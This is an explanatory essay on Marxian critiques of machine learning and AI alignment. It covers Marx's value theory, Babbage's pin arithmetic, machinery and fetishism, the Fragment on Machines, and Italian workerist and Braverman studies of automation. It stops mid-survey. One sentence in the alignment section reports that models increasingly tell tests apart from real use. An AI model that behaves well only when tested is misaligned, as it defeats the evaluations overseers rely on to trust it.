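# Marxian Political Economy and Machine Learning: Machines, Social Relations and the Critique of AI Alignment

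## Capital, machine learning and alignment: the basic ideas

Marxian political economy, a tradition that goes back to Karl Marx (1818–1883), studies how a society organises production: who owns the tools and materials, who does the work, and who gets the product. Since the 2010s, and more often since 2023, writers in this tradition have turned to machine learning, in which a program takes its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Several of them also criticise AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Marx held that a machine is capital only within certain relations between people. These writers say the same of an AI model, and they think alignment research mostly leaves those relations out.

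Suppose a warehouse worker asks a chatbot to draft a message calling her colleagues out on a strike that is illegal in their country, and the chatbot refuses. An alignment researcher would ask whether the refusal follows human values, or at least the values the chatbot's designers intended, and whether the chatbot would still refuse if she reworded the request. A Marxist would ask who owns the chatbot, who labelled the examples that trained it to refuse, and whose rule it applied.

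The case is invented, but Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, gives the denial of illegal requests as a typical objective of alignment training. Chalkidis also examined the public documentation of six families of language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with questions close to the Marxist's. It was often unclear who had decided on the objectives, and the documents gave little information on how the companies chose and trained the people who rated the models' answers. These findings concern disclosure, since a company can have a careful procedure without publishing it. Still, an outsider would often be unable to find out whose rule the chatbot applied.

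### A working day in Marx's terms

Marx worked through a small example in an 1865 lecture, later published as *Value, Price and Profit*. The example assumes that the value of a commodity (anything people make for sale) depends on the labour time that society needs, on average, to produce it, and that an hour of average labour corresponds to half a shilling.

A spinner works twelve hours a day in someone else's mill and is paid three shillings. In Marx's account, the mill owner has bought labour power, the capacity to work, as distinct from the work itself. Like anything else on the market, labour power has a price, which depends on what it costs to keep the worker and the worker's family going. Marx added in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that this cost has a "historical and moral element", because what counts as a necessity differs between countries and periods. Here the day's necessities take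 six hours of labour to produce, so labour power costs three shillings a day, but the owner has bought the use of it for the whole day. Marx compared the spinner to a horse, since what a horse eats and how long it can carry a rider are separate quantities.

| Part of the yarn's value | Hours of labour | Shillings | Marx's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, machinery and other materials used up | 24 | 12 | constant capital |
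| The part of the spinner's day that covers the wage | 6 | 3 | replaces variable capital |
| The rest of the spinner's day | 6 | 3 | surplus value |
| Yarn, sold at its value | 36 | 18 | |

The owner spends fifteen shillings and takes in eighteen. The difference is surplus value, the value workers add beyond the value of their wage, which the owner keeps. The owner paid the full price for labour power and sold the yarn for what it was worth, so nobody was cheated. Marx wanted to explain how profit could arise even under these conditions.

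Marx called spending on machinery and materials constant capital because he thought they only pass on value they already have. A machine worth £1,000 that lasts 1,000 days passes £1 of value to each day's product. Marx argued that a machine can never pass on more value than it loses, however useful it is. He called spending on wages variable capital because the worker both replaces that sum and adds to it. In the spinner's case, the ratio of constant to variable capital is four to one. Marxists call this ratio the organic composition of capital, insofar as it reflects the technique in use. The owner's three shillings are a 100% return on wages but only a 20% return on total spending.

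Marx wrote the movement of capital as M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities (here cotton, machinery and labour power) and the sale of the product brings in more money. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes has finished once she has the clothes, but someone who turns £100 into £110 has the same reason to enlarge the new sum as the old one. Marx concluded that the circulation of capital has no limit. Capital, in his sense, is value that someone invests to yield more value.

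The spinner agrees to the bargain because she has nothing else to sell. If she owned the cotton and the machine and sold the yarn herself, she would keep all six shillings that her twelve hours added. The machine would be the same, but the relations of production would be different. These relations are who owns the means of production, who works for whom and who controls the work. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argues that they are the foundation of a society, and that its law, politics and philosophy, which he calls "ideological forms", rise on top of them. In the sense that matters for AI, ideology means ideas that present one class's interests, or one historical order, as universal or natural.

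The weak point in this arithmetic is the premise that only labour adds value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx reports the economist John Roemer's objection that the same sums work with corn in place of labour, so that corn would appear to be the one thing that yields more value than goes into producing it. The premise also implies that industries with many workers and few machines should earn higher rates of profit than others, and they don't. Marx saw this difficulty, but his solution had technical faults. Exploitation can still be defined without the premise. Roemer defines it as an unequal exchange of labour, so a person who works eight hours for a wage that buys at most a coat that took four hours to make is exploited, whatever determines prices.

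Most of the Marxist case about AI depends only on the relations of production, in which some people own the systems, others work on them, and the owners decide what the systems are for. The answer to whether AI can itself be a source of value or profit, however, does depend on the disputed premise.

### How a language model is made

The chatbot in the strike example would be a language model with some software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, divides the development of such systems into stages that overlap in practice.

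Developers first collect an immense amount of text from across the internet. Then they clean it by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful material and trying to balance topics and languages. Both the text and the cleaning involve human work. People wrote the text, usually for purposes unrelated to AI, and part of the cleaning is done by data workers, people whom firms pay to label, write, rate or moderate material for AI systems.

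The next stage is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a stretch of text. When it is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In Marx's terms, the cost is mostly constant capital, although it also includes the engineers' wages. The resulting base model writes fluently and holds a great deal of information, but it is poor at doing what a user asks.

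To make it do so, developers train it further on examples and ratings. People write instructions together with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare alternative answers to the same request and mark which they prefer, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. The refusal in the strike case most likely began here, with someone at the company deciding that the chatbot should turn down illegal requests and raters following guidelines based on that decision to mark refusals above compliance. The warehouse worker sees none of these people when she types her message.

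Developers no longer rely only on human ratings. As Chalkidis describes, they increasingly have a model produce or judge answers according to written objectives, and train on the result. This step no longer needs raters, though it still needs people to write the objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls this phase "highly labour-intensive", but adds that such synthetic data is making it less so. How far that reduction goes matters a good deal for an argument based on the labour that goes into AI.

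Another kind of training uses tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and is rewarded if the result is correct, without a rater judging it. The human work comes earlier, since someone, or by now perhaps another model, has to supply the problems and tests. This method suits mathematics and code, but a computer can't check the answer to a question such as whether a chatbot should help with an unlawful strike.

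The last stage is deployment. The company connects the model to a chat interface, web access and often a separate filter that blocks certain requests, so a refusal might come from the filter rather than the model. Users also become part of the process, because developers collect their feedback and use it in later updates. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that alone keeps the number of possible owners small.

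### What alignment researchers mean by alignment

As LaCroix (2026) notes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, people usually take AI alignment to mean getting AI systems to behave as humans intend, or in line with what humans value. In practice, this involves three tasks.

Someone has to specify the goal in a form that training can use, and that form is nearly always a proxy for the real aim. For example, training may use a rater's preference as a proxy for a good answer, or "refuse illegal requests" as a proxy for "do no harm". The strike case is awkward because the proxy and the aim may differ there. Researchers call this mismatch the problem of outer alignment.

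The system then has to adopt the goal. This is the problem of inner alignment, and even a flawless specification does not solve it. If every example about strikes in the training data ended in a refusal, the model might have learned to refuse what is illegal or to refuse anything about strikes. Both rules fit those examples, but only the second would lead the model to refuse a question about a lawful strike.

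People also have to oversee the system, which means noticing when it goes wrong and being able to correct it. LaCroix borrows from economics the idea of a principal, such as an employer, who delegates a task to an agent whose actions the principal cannot fully observe. Even an agent with the right objective can then do things the principal would not want. In practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it used to. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

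LaCroix treats whose intentions count as a separate dimension of alignment, alongside objectives and information, and points out that a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently for one group at the expense of others. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, of institutions through which the people affected can contest how a system behaves. Some writers on alignment, then, do ask "aligned with whom?". The Marxist contribution is to answer that under present relations of production it will tend to be the owners, and to doubt that better procedures can change this while ownership stays as it is.

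### Alignment, AI safety and AI ethics

People often use "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "alignment" interchangeably. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives working definitions that fit most usage. AI ethics studies harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety aims to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe by aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. On these definitions, alignment is only one part of safety, because a chatbot aligned with its user could still endanger everyone else by helping that user build a weapon.

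The boundaries between alignment, safety and ethics are not firm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat alignment as the wider term and safety and ethics as two tracks within it, whose researchers disagree about what alignment means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning.

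As bodies of research, at any rate, safety and ethics are far apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, scored some 3,500 papers from the two fields and classed about 95% as not engaging with the other side. Most of that is probably specialisation and not hostility, because a paper that simply never mentions the other field scores low on engagement, and only 32 papers fell into the class of open confrontation. The two fields also share worries about transparency and weak governance. Their relative size has changed quickly. Silva and Oduro had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and safety grew from 0.5% of them in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. (Each paper could go into only one class, so work that belongs to both counts once.)

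Like AI ethicists, the Marxist critics are concerned about present harms, but they first ask who produces AI and who owns it.

### Three claims to test

Their argument contains three claims. Each has a mild version that hardly anyone would deny and a strong version that needs evidence.

1. **Labour shapes AI.** That raters' choices end up in a model's behaviour is simply how RLHF works. The strong version is that the way firms divide up and supervise work determines what kind of machine gets built. It would be in trouble if designs turned out to follow from mathematics and the supply of chips alone, or if models came out much the same whoever rated them and under whatever conditions.

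2. **Data extraction shapes AI.** Models need data, and no one disputes it. The critics mean something more by "extraction": firms take what people made for other purposes, without paying them or giving them a say, and turn it into private property, and this affects both what the systems are like and who gains from them. An obvious reply is that copying a text leaves the author still in possession of it. The critics therefore have to show what the author has lost, or what the firm has gained that it ought to have shared.

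3. **Ownership shapes AI, and also the talk of its safety.** One half of this concerns the systems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that an economy whose goal is endless growth can hardly be expected to produce AI with a different goal, so that the economy has to be aligned first. The other half concerns research, and here *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a critic for whom alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". Against the first half, an alignment researcher can answer that a workers' cooperative training a model would also have to specify a goal, get the model to adopt it and check that it had. Against the second, a company may well profit from warnings about dangerous AI, and the warnings may be correct all the same.

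## Babbage and Marx on machinery, 1832–1867

Charles Babbage (1791–1871), an English mathematician, spent much of his life trying to build a calculating machine. He also toured many workshops and published what he learned in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), a popular manual on manufacturing. Babbage did not oppose factory owners, but Marx read the book in French translation and adopted part of its account of where machines come from. Through Marx, the book came to influence Marxist arguments about AI.

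### The division of labour and the price of pins

Adam Smith had given three reasons why people produce more when they divide a job between them. Each worker gets quicker at one operation, nobody loses time changing tasks, and someone invents machines. Babbage explained how the third might happen. A worker who does nothing but cut metal on a lathe will notice that one angle of the tool gives the cleanest cut, and will think of fixing it there. The tool also has to move slowly and evenly along the metal, which suggests using a screw. Together these ideas lead to the sliding rest, a carriage that holds the tool in place of the hand. Once every step has its own simple tool, someone can make a machine by joining the tools together and driving them from one source of power.

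Babbage's first principle is that the division of labour suggests the machine. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, calls this the labour theory of automation and extends it to AI. Babbage himself qualified the principle, as he thought workers were good at devising tools but that combining the tools into a machine required mechanical drawing and a wide knowledge of other machines.

His second principle concerns wages. If one person makes the whole article, the employer has to hire somebody skilled enough for the hardest step and strong enough for the heaviest, and pay that person's rate all day. An employer who splits the work can buy exactly the skill and strength each step needs. Babbage thought Smith had missed this, and that it mattered more than the other three reasons for dividing work. He worked it out for a pound of pins, about 5,500. The last column of the table (figures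 rounded) applies the rate of the best-paid worker, the man who tinned the pins at six shillings a day, or about sixpence an hour.

| Step | Who did it | Hours | Actual cost (pence) | Cost at the tinner's rate (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | man | 0.36 | 1.25 | 2.18 |
| Straightening it | woman and girl | 0.60 | 0.43 | 3.60 |
| Pointing | man | 0.30 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| Making the heads | man and boy | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
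| Fixing the heads | woman | 4.00 | 5.00 | 24.00 |
| Tinning | man and woman | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Putting the pins in paper | woman | 2.13 | 3.20 | 12.79 |
| Total | | 7.69 | 12.87 | 46.14 |

The pins would cost about three and a half times as much if the tinner made them alone, even if he worked as fast as the ten specialists. About 86% of the saving comes from two steps done by women, fixing the heads and papering. Babbage treated the wages as a measure of skill, but a woman's wage in 1832 also depended on what other work she could get, so the table probably measures bargaining power as well.

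### Logarithms made like pins

Babbage believed that the same principles applied to mental work, and cited the making of mathematical tables in France. After the Revolution, the French government wanted new tables to go with its decimal system. Gaspard de Prony, who had promised to produce them, worked out that even with three or four able helpers he would not live to finish. According to an account Babbage reprinted, de Prony then picked up *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

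He set up three groups. Five or six of the best mathematicians in France chose the formulas. Seven or eight people competent at calculation turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the results. Sixty to eighty others did the bulk of the work, using only addition and subtraction. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. The finished tables filled seventeen large volumes.

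Addition was enough because of the method of differences. The gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the gaps between those are always 2. Someone who starts with the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can therefore continue the table indefinitely by addition alone. Adding 3 to 1 gives the second square, 4. Adding 2 to 3 gives the next gap, 5, and adding that to 4 gives the third square, 9.

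A machine can do this too. Babbage asked readers to imagine three clocks side by side, where each stroke of the third moves the hand of the second forward one division, and each stroke of the second does the same to the first. His Difference Engine worked this way with columns of figures, and he expected it to replace de Prony's whole third group. He got about a ninth of the planned machine working but never finished the rest.

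The difference engine is a very clear example of the first principle, because people had already reduced calculation to simple addition before a machine existed to do it. But they could do so only because of the method of differences, which de Prony was already teaching. Both the mathematics and the division of labour went into the design, and it is hard to separate their contributions.

Marx accepted Babbage's definition of a machine with a reservation, calling him right "in one sense" in his economic manuscripts of 1861–63. A few years earlier, in the notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*, he had written that machines arise mostly from the division of labour, not from applying science to production. The division of labour makes each worker's operations more and more mechanical, until a mechanism can take the worker's place. Invention becomes a business that draws directly on science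 only in a more advanced industry. In *Capital*, Marx added that each step in a workshop that relies on hand tools has to suit the person who does it. An engineer designing a system of machines can ignore that and divide the process as mechanics and chemistry allow. For Marx, then, the old division of labour explains the first machines in a trade better than it explains later ones.

### Machine, capital and fetishism

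In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx attacked the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon for treating machinery as an economic category. Marx argued that machinery is a productive force, and no more an economic category than the ox that pulls a plough. He did consider the modern workshop an economic category, because it is a relation between people in production.

Two years later, in *Wage Labour and Capital*, Marx turned to the economists' definition of capital as stored-up labour that serves as a means to new production. By that definition any tool is capital. Marx replied that a cotton-spinning machine is a machine for spinning cotton, and "only under certain conditions does it become capital". In his drafts of the early 1860s, he compared machinery to a chair. A chair with four legs and a velvet cover may serve as a throne, but nothing about it as a seat makes it one. In the same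 way, spindles aren't capital by nature just because wage workers use them at present.

In chapter 33 of *Capital*, Marx called capital a social relation between persons that works through things. His example was a Mr Peel, who took £50,000 worth of supplies and equipment to Western Australia along with, by Marx's account, 3,000 working people. Land was easy to get there, so the workers left him, and he had nobody even to fetch water from the river. Peel still had his equipment, but it was no longer capital because he had no workers to employ with it.

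People sometimes shorten all this to "the machine is a social relation". The shorthand correctly implies that a machine's power to yield a profit, and its owner's power over those who work at it, come from relations between people. But it blurs the difference between the machine and the capital. A loom weaves cloth whoever owns it. Marx needed that difference because he wanted workers to take over the machines rather than smash them. If the loom itself were the relation, a change of owner would achieve nothing. The shorthand also hides the harder question of whether capital only uses machines that would have looked much the same anyway, or also affects which machines people build and how. None of these passages settles that question, but the chapter on machinery in *Capital* has more on it.

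Marx used the word *fetishism* for the mistake of treating a power that arises from relations between people as a natural property of a thing. In drafts from the 1860s he accused economists of this mistake. People also make it when they believe that machines produce profit as apple trees produce apples, or when they blame the power loom for the weavers' hunger. Marx described how English workers first attacked machines and only slowly learned to attack the way employers used them. He also mocked economists who treated any complaint about that use as a complaint about machinery. He compared their reasoning to that of Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame and that a world without knives would sink back into barbarism.

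To show that somebody is guilty of fetishism, one has to show that the power they attribute to a thing would disappear if the social relations were different. A boiler, for example, can explode whoever owns it, so a person who warns of this has not confused a relation with a thing.

### Why owners want machines, and when they buy them

Marx opens his chapter on machinery with John Stuart Mill's doubt that mechanical inventions had ever lightened anyone's daily work. He answers that machinery under capitalism isn't meant to lighten work, but to shorten the part of the day in which workers cover their own wages and so lengthen the part they give to the owner. Marx calls the extra surplus value gained this way relative surplus value.

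A spinner works twelve hours a day, six of which cover her wage. If better machinery across the economy cuts the time needed to produce her food, clothing and housing from six hours to four, her wage can fall by a third and still buy the same things. The owner then gets eight hours of surplus labour instead of six, and the rate of surplus value rises from 100% to 200%, although the spinner works the same hours and consumes as much as before.

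No single mill owner can bring this about, because yarn is only a small part of what workers buy. Each owner instead seeks a temporary advantage. Suppose a spinner normally spins 12 pounds of cotton in a 12-hour day, adding an hour of labour to each pound, and one owner finds a machine that raises this to 24 pounds. Leave aside the value passed on by the cotton and the wear of the machine. The other mills still set the price, so each pound still counts as an hour of labour. To sell the extra yarn, the owner charges the equivalent of three quarters of an hour per pound, and the day's work then counts as 18 hours. Six cover the wage and twelve are surplus, twice what the competitors get. Once they have all bought the machine, the price falls to half an hour per pound, the day's work counts as 12 hours again and the extra surplus disappears. Yarn stays cheaper, which makes labour power very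 slightly cheaper too.

Marx thought this solved an old riddle from the French economist François Quesnay, who had asked why capitalists care only about the exchange value of their goods and yet keep trying to lower it. Marx's answer, as Heinrich (2013) explains in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, was that capitalists care about the surplus value in their goods, which cheaper production increases. Most of this argument holds without the labour theory of value, because an owner with lower costs than competitors earns extra profit until they catch up, whatever determines prices.

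Owners do not, however, buy every machine that saves labour. Suppose a machine takes 100 hours of labour to make and saves 150 hours of work over its lifetime. Society saves 50 hours by using it. But the owner compares the cost of the machine with the wages it would replace. If wages equal the value workers produce in half the working day, the wages for 150 hours equal the value produced in 75. The machine costs the equivalent of 100 hours, so the owner keeps hiring people because it is cheaper.

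In general, if *m* is the labour a machine contains, *s* the labour it saves and *w* the share of the working day that covers the wage, society gains whenever *m* < *s*, but the owner gains only when *m* < *w* × *s*. In the example, the owner would buy the machine once it took more than two thirds of the day, or eight hours out of twelve, to cover the wage. Workers who owned the mill together and kept all the value they added would buy it at once.

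Marx gave examples of the rule. An American stone-breaking machine found no buyers in England, because the labourers who did this work earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. English inventors designed machines that only North American employers used. Women still hauled canal boats in places where a horse would have cost more. Conversely, when the Factory Acts limited children's hours and so made their labour more expensive, woollen mills replaced the children with machinery.

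Any firm compares the price of a machine with the wages it saves, and mainstream economists would also expect low wages to slow mechanisation. Marx adds that the owner's calculation differs from society's, which assumes that hours of labour are a sensible measure of what society uses to make things. If they are, the rule is probably his best argument that relations of production shape technology. The same machine, with the same productivity, gets used in one country and not in another because of how the working day is divided between workers and owners.

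### The worker in the factory

Marx divided developed machinery into three parts: a motor, the gearing that transmits its force, and the working machine that handles the material. He argued that the industrial revolution began with the working machine. Steam engines had existed since the end of the seventeenth century without causing such a revolution, and the new working machines created the need for better engines. These machines overcame the limits of the human body. In Germany some employers had tried to make one spinner work two wheels at once with both hands and feet, but Marx noted that very few people could do it, while the spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the start.

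Once the machine handles the tool, employers no longer pay for the worker's skill in handling it. The worker follows the machine's movements, and the employer can replace him without stopping production. Marx called the worker a "mere living appendage" of the mechanism. He then tried to separate the machine's part in this from capital's. Andrew Ure, a great admirer of factories, had described the automatic factory both as many workers skilfully tending a system of machines and as a vast automaton with the workers among its organs. Marx wrote that the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital.

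This is neat, but I am not the only possible reader of the chapter to be left with a doubt.

A cooperative mill would have the same spinning machines, and its members would have to keep up with them too. But the members could decide how fast and how long to run the machines, the two things that factory workers and owners fought over.

It seems odd that a machine which saves labour should lengthen the working day, but the owner has reasons. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years makes as much as one that runs 8 hours a day for fifteen, and it earns back its price twice as fast. Speed matters because a better or cheaper machine may come along and make the old one worth less, which Marx called moral depreciation. There was a further pressure, in his view. If only living labour yields surplus value, an owner who replaces 24 workers with 2 has lost most of the source, and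 will try to get more hours from those who remain. (His theory of a falling rate of profit starts from the same thought.)

When Parliament limited working hours, owners made the work more intense. In 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day in his two Preston mills from twelve hours to eleven, and after about a year he was getting the same output at the same cost. He had not changed the machines in the weaving department. Lord Ashley told the House of Commons that a worker following a pair of spinning mules walked 8 miles a day in 1815 and 20 miles or more in 1832. Ashley was campaigning for shorter hours and had a reason to pick striking figures, but Gardner, as a mill owner, did not share that motive. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector who had predicted that shorter hours would reduce output, later admitted he was wrong.

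Marx also called machinery the most powerful weapon against strikes. His best evidence comes from James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told a government commission that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he brought in self-acting tools, cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and made considerably more profit. This is good evidence of a motive. It is less clear whether the strikes changed what engineers invented, since a tool that halves the number of men would have appealed to Nasmyth without a strike too. Pasquinelli names strong resistance and high labour costs together as the conditions that bring automation. The two are hard to separate, because a successful strike raises wages and the adoption rule then favours the machine.

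### The "Fragment on Machines"

In 1858, nine years before *Capital*, Marx expected machinery to have a more dramatic effect. In a passage of the *Grundrisse* that later readers named the "Fragment on Machines", he argued that as industry develops, the wealth it creates depends less on how long people work and more on science and technology. The worker steps aside from production and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Labour time then stops being the measure of wealth, and production based on exchange value breaks down. Capital causes this breakdown itself, because it keeps reducing the labour that goods require while still measuring wealth by labour. Everyone would then have free time to develop as they like.

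The same pages contain the phrase "general intellect", which Marx wrote in English. He calls machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and says their development indicates how far general social knowledge has become a direct force of production. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the phrase to the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s. The phrase understandably attracts people who write about AI models, which developers build from an enormous stock of other people's writing.

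Heinrich argues that the Fragment is a mistake which Marx later corrected. Marx assumed that machines would go on replacing labour without limit, but owners stop where a machine costs more than the wages it saves. He also wrote that labour was ceasing to be the source of wealth, without making clear whether he meant useful things or value. Labour was never the only great source of useful things, since nature and tools contribute too, and it remains the source of value, including the labour that went into the machines. Labour time therefore remains the measure of value, and the collapse Marx predicted does not follow. Heinrich adds that even if value became difficult to measure, it's unclear why capitalism should collapse. He suspects that Marx did not question the argument because a world economic crisis had just begun in 1857 and Marx expected a revolution. The crisis was soon over. In *Capital*,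 Marx treats the supposedly fatal contradiction as no more than Quesnay's riddle, which he solves with relative surplus value.

The criticism of the last step is convincing, but the others are less decisive. The limit set by wages moves because machines get cheaper when other machines make them, as Marx observed in *Capital*. The claim that labour remains the measure of value is true by definition if value is average social labour. A reader who doubts that premise is unlikely to think Heinrich has proved anything about how automation affects an economy, though he has shown that the Fragment and *Capital* are inconsistent.

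Marxists also disagree about what the general intellect is. *Marx against Marx* argues that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital, meaning machinery and other lasting equipment, and finds its treatment of labour too narrow. Some Italian workerists, Marxists who put workers' struggles at the centre of their theory, refused to confine the general intellect to machines. *General Intellect* explains that locating social knowledge only in machinery can easily lead to the belief that automation will free people from wage labour by itself. Marx's wording favours the narrower reading, since he used the phrase just once, in a sentence about fixed capital. But the workerists have a point about how knowledge works in practice, because knowledge built into a machine is of little use once nobody understands it.

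### Does the mill make the society?

The best-known line supporting a determinist reading of Marx comes from *The Poverty of Philosophy*, where he wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. On this reading, technology comes first and social relations adapt to it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the most careful defence of such a view in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He started from the idea that people who face scarcity and are reasonably intelligent and rational tend to improve their productive forces and seldom give up an improvement. A society then has its particular relations of production because they help those forces grow, much as birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Cohen could therefore accept that relations greatly affect technology, since his explanation relies on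 that effect. He could also accept that a spinning machine is capital only under certain conditions, because he distinguished a thing's material properties from its social ones.

Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, reads *Capital* as arguing that social relations, above all the division of labour under the wage system, drive the development of machines, rather than the reverse. Marx's rule for when capitalists adopt machines supports this reading, and so does the order of events in *Capital*. Capitalists employed wage workers with hand tools long before they had steam power, and the early steam engine changed little. But Marx also writes in the chapter on machinery that machines make cooperation a technical necessity and that machine spinning made machine weaving necessary, so the influence runs in both directions.

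Marx's history of the ribbon loom shows how hard it is to choose between Cohen's view and the relational one. The loom wove several ribbons at once, and the story went that the mayor of Danzig had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned, for fear of unemployment. Leiden prohibited it after riots, Hamburg burned one in public, and an imperial edict of 1685 banned it throughout Germany. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. On the relational view, this is evidence that politics kept a working machine out of use for well over a century. Cohen could reply that the loom was eventually adopted. The difference has practical consequences for AI. If Cohen is right, ownership will sooner or later adapt to whatever the technology needs in order to grow, whereas on the relational reading a society that changed the ownership first could expect to get different machines.

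## Studies of automation and control at work since 1961

In the early 1960s, most Italian Marxists believed that technical progress was independent of class relations, according to *Capitalist Technology and Capitalist Planning*, a history of the period. They thought that owners might misuse a new machine and that unions should correct the misuse, but that the machine was the next step in a rational development. Raniero Panzieri, a socialist who co-founded the journal *Quaderni Rossi* (Red Notebooks), attacked this view in its first issue in 1961. He argued that capital had determined the path of technology all along, so there was no independent rational development for capitalists to distort.

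Some writers in the labour movement had praised Methods-Time Measurement, which splits manual work into small motions and sets a time for each, because technicians who study times also have to study methods. They expected that the divided jobs would eventually be recombined, and that skilled technicians would outgrow the owners' narrow interests. Panzieri replied that owners could use each new technique to strengthen their authority, and that nothing in the technique guaranteed that it would weaken that authority. The more machinery a factory contains, the more an owner loses when workers depart from the production plan, so planning and discipline grow together. Marx called this real subsumption, in which capital reorganises the work itself instead of just taking over existing ways of working.

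Panzieri's evidence was mostly quotations from *Capital*, which are better evidence of what Marx thought than of what happened in Italian factories. He still thought automatic factories could come under the control of their workers, but he did not say how much of the machinery the workers would have to rebuild first.

### The conveyor at Olivetti

In the summer of 1961, Romano Alquati, a member of the same circle, and a dozen or so local activists held discussions with about a hundred workers at Olivetti, which made typewriters and calculators in Ivrea, near Turin. The workers distrusted sociologists because some had tried out new work rhythms on them. Alquati therefore took the findings back to the workers for further discussion, and hoped that they would organise as a result. He called the method co-research.

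In *Organic Composition of Capital and Labor Power at Olivetti*, a translation of his earlier article, Alquati (2013) describes how the conveyor took over the supervisor's job, leaving the supervisor to deal with whatever went wrong. The conveyor carried parts between workstations at a steady speed set elsewhere in the company. Jobs that naturally took different lengths of time all had to be done in the time of the shortest, and the pace increased month by month.

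In one kind of workshop that supplied the big firms, about 60 young women assembled components by hand, without a conveyor, to a big firm's schedule. The owner, a former worker with a party card, complained to the union when they went on strike. If these women were under the same pressure as workers on a conveyor, then much of the effect Alquati attributed to the machine came from the contract with the big firm. Alquati did not try to take a representative sample, so his inquiry is better evidence of how control worked than of how common it was.

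Olivetti also built computers, and Alquati's most original idea was about the information its workers produced. Pasquinelli explains in *The Labour of Information* that the company's offices collected "control information" to monitor the workers and the process. But Alquati noticed that workers constantly measured, judged and made small decisions that no instruction covered, and that the product and even the running of the machines depended on these. He called this "valorising information" because he thought it was how workers put value into the product. That claim rests on Marx's disputed premise that only labour adds value. Even without the premise, Alquati made a useful observation that a factory runs partly on knowledge its managers don't have, which gives them a reason to try to acquire it.

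Mario Tronti, another contributor, argued in *Lenin In England* (1964) that in advanced capitalism workers' struggles come first and capital adapts to them. He wrote that he and his colleagues had also put capitalist development first and the workers second, and that "this is a mistake". He explained the reunification of the world market, for instance, by the need to control a working class that was already international, rather than by the need to sell goods, as economists did.

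Tronti accepted that such a thesis had to rest on historical fact, but the essay contains very little historical evidence. Nasmyth's response to the strikes of 1851 is the kind of case he needed, although wages may explain it just as well. According to *Mario Tronti, 1931-2023* (Mandarini, 2024), Tronti later decided that his claim was true only of a particular period, which ended with the decline of large-scale industry and of the postwar settlement between business, unions and the state.

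### Braverman on planning and doing

The English-speaking debate began with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a former coppersmith, started from the employer's problem of turning purchased labour power into actual work. This is difficult when the worker knows more about the job than the employer, because only the worker can tell how long a task really takes.

Braverman thought that Frederick W. Taylor (1856–1915), the American engineer who founded "scientific management", had solved this problem for employers. He drew three principles from Taylor's writings:

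1. Managers collect the knowledge that workers have built up, so that the job no longer depends on any worker's skill.
2. They move all planning into an office. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.
3. They use their monopoly of this knowledge to tell workers what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

A machinist used to decide how fast to run a lathe and how deep to cut. Under Taylor's system, engineers time the machinist and experiment with the lathe, the planning office works out the best settings, and the machinist receives a card with instructions. The employer can then hire someone cheaper, which is the saving Babbage had calculated for pin-making. Braverman called the result deskilling. He wrote that scientific management studies "the adaptation of labor to the needs of capital", not the laws of work in general.

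Critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for the craftsman. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this objection in his introduction. Other objections were more damaging. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026), a survey of this literature for researchers who design computer systems, describes three writers who thought Braverman had portrayed workers as too passive.

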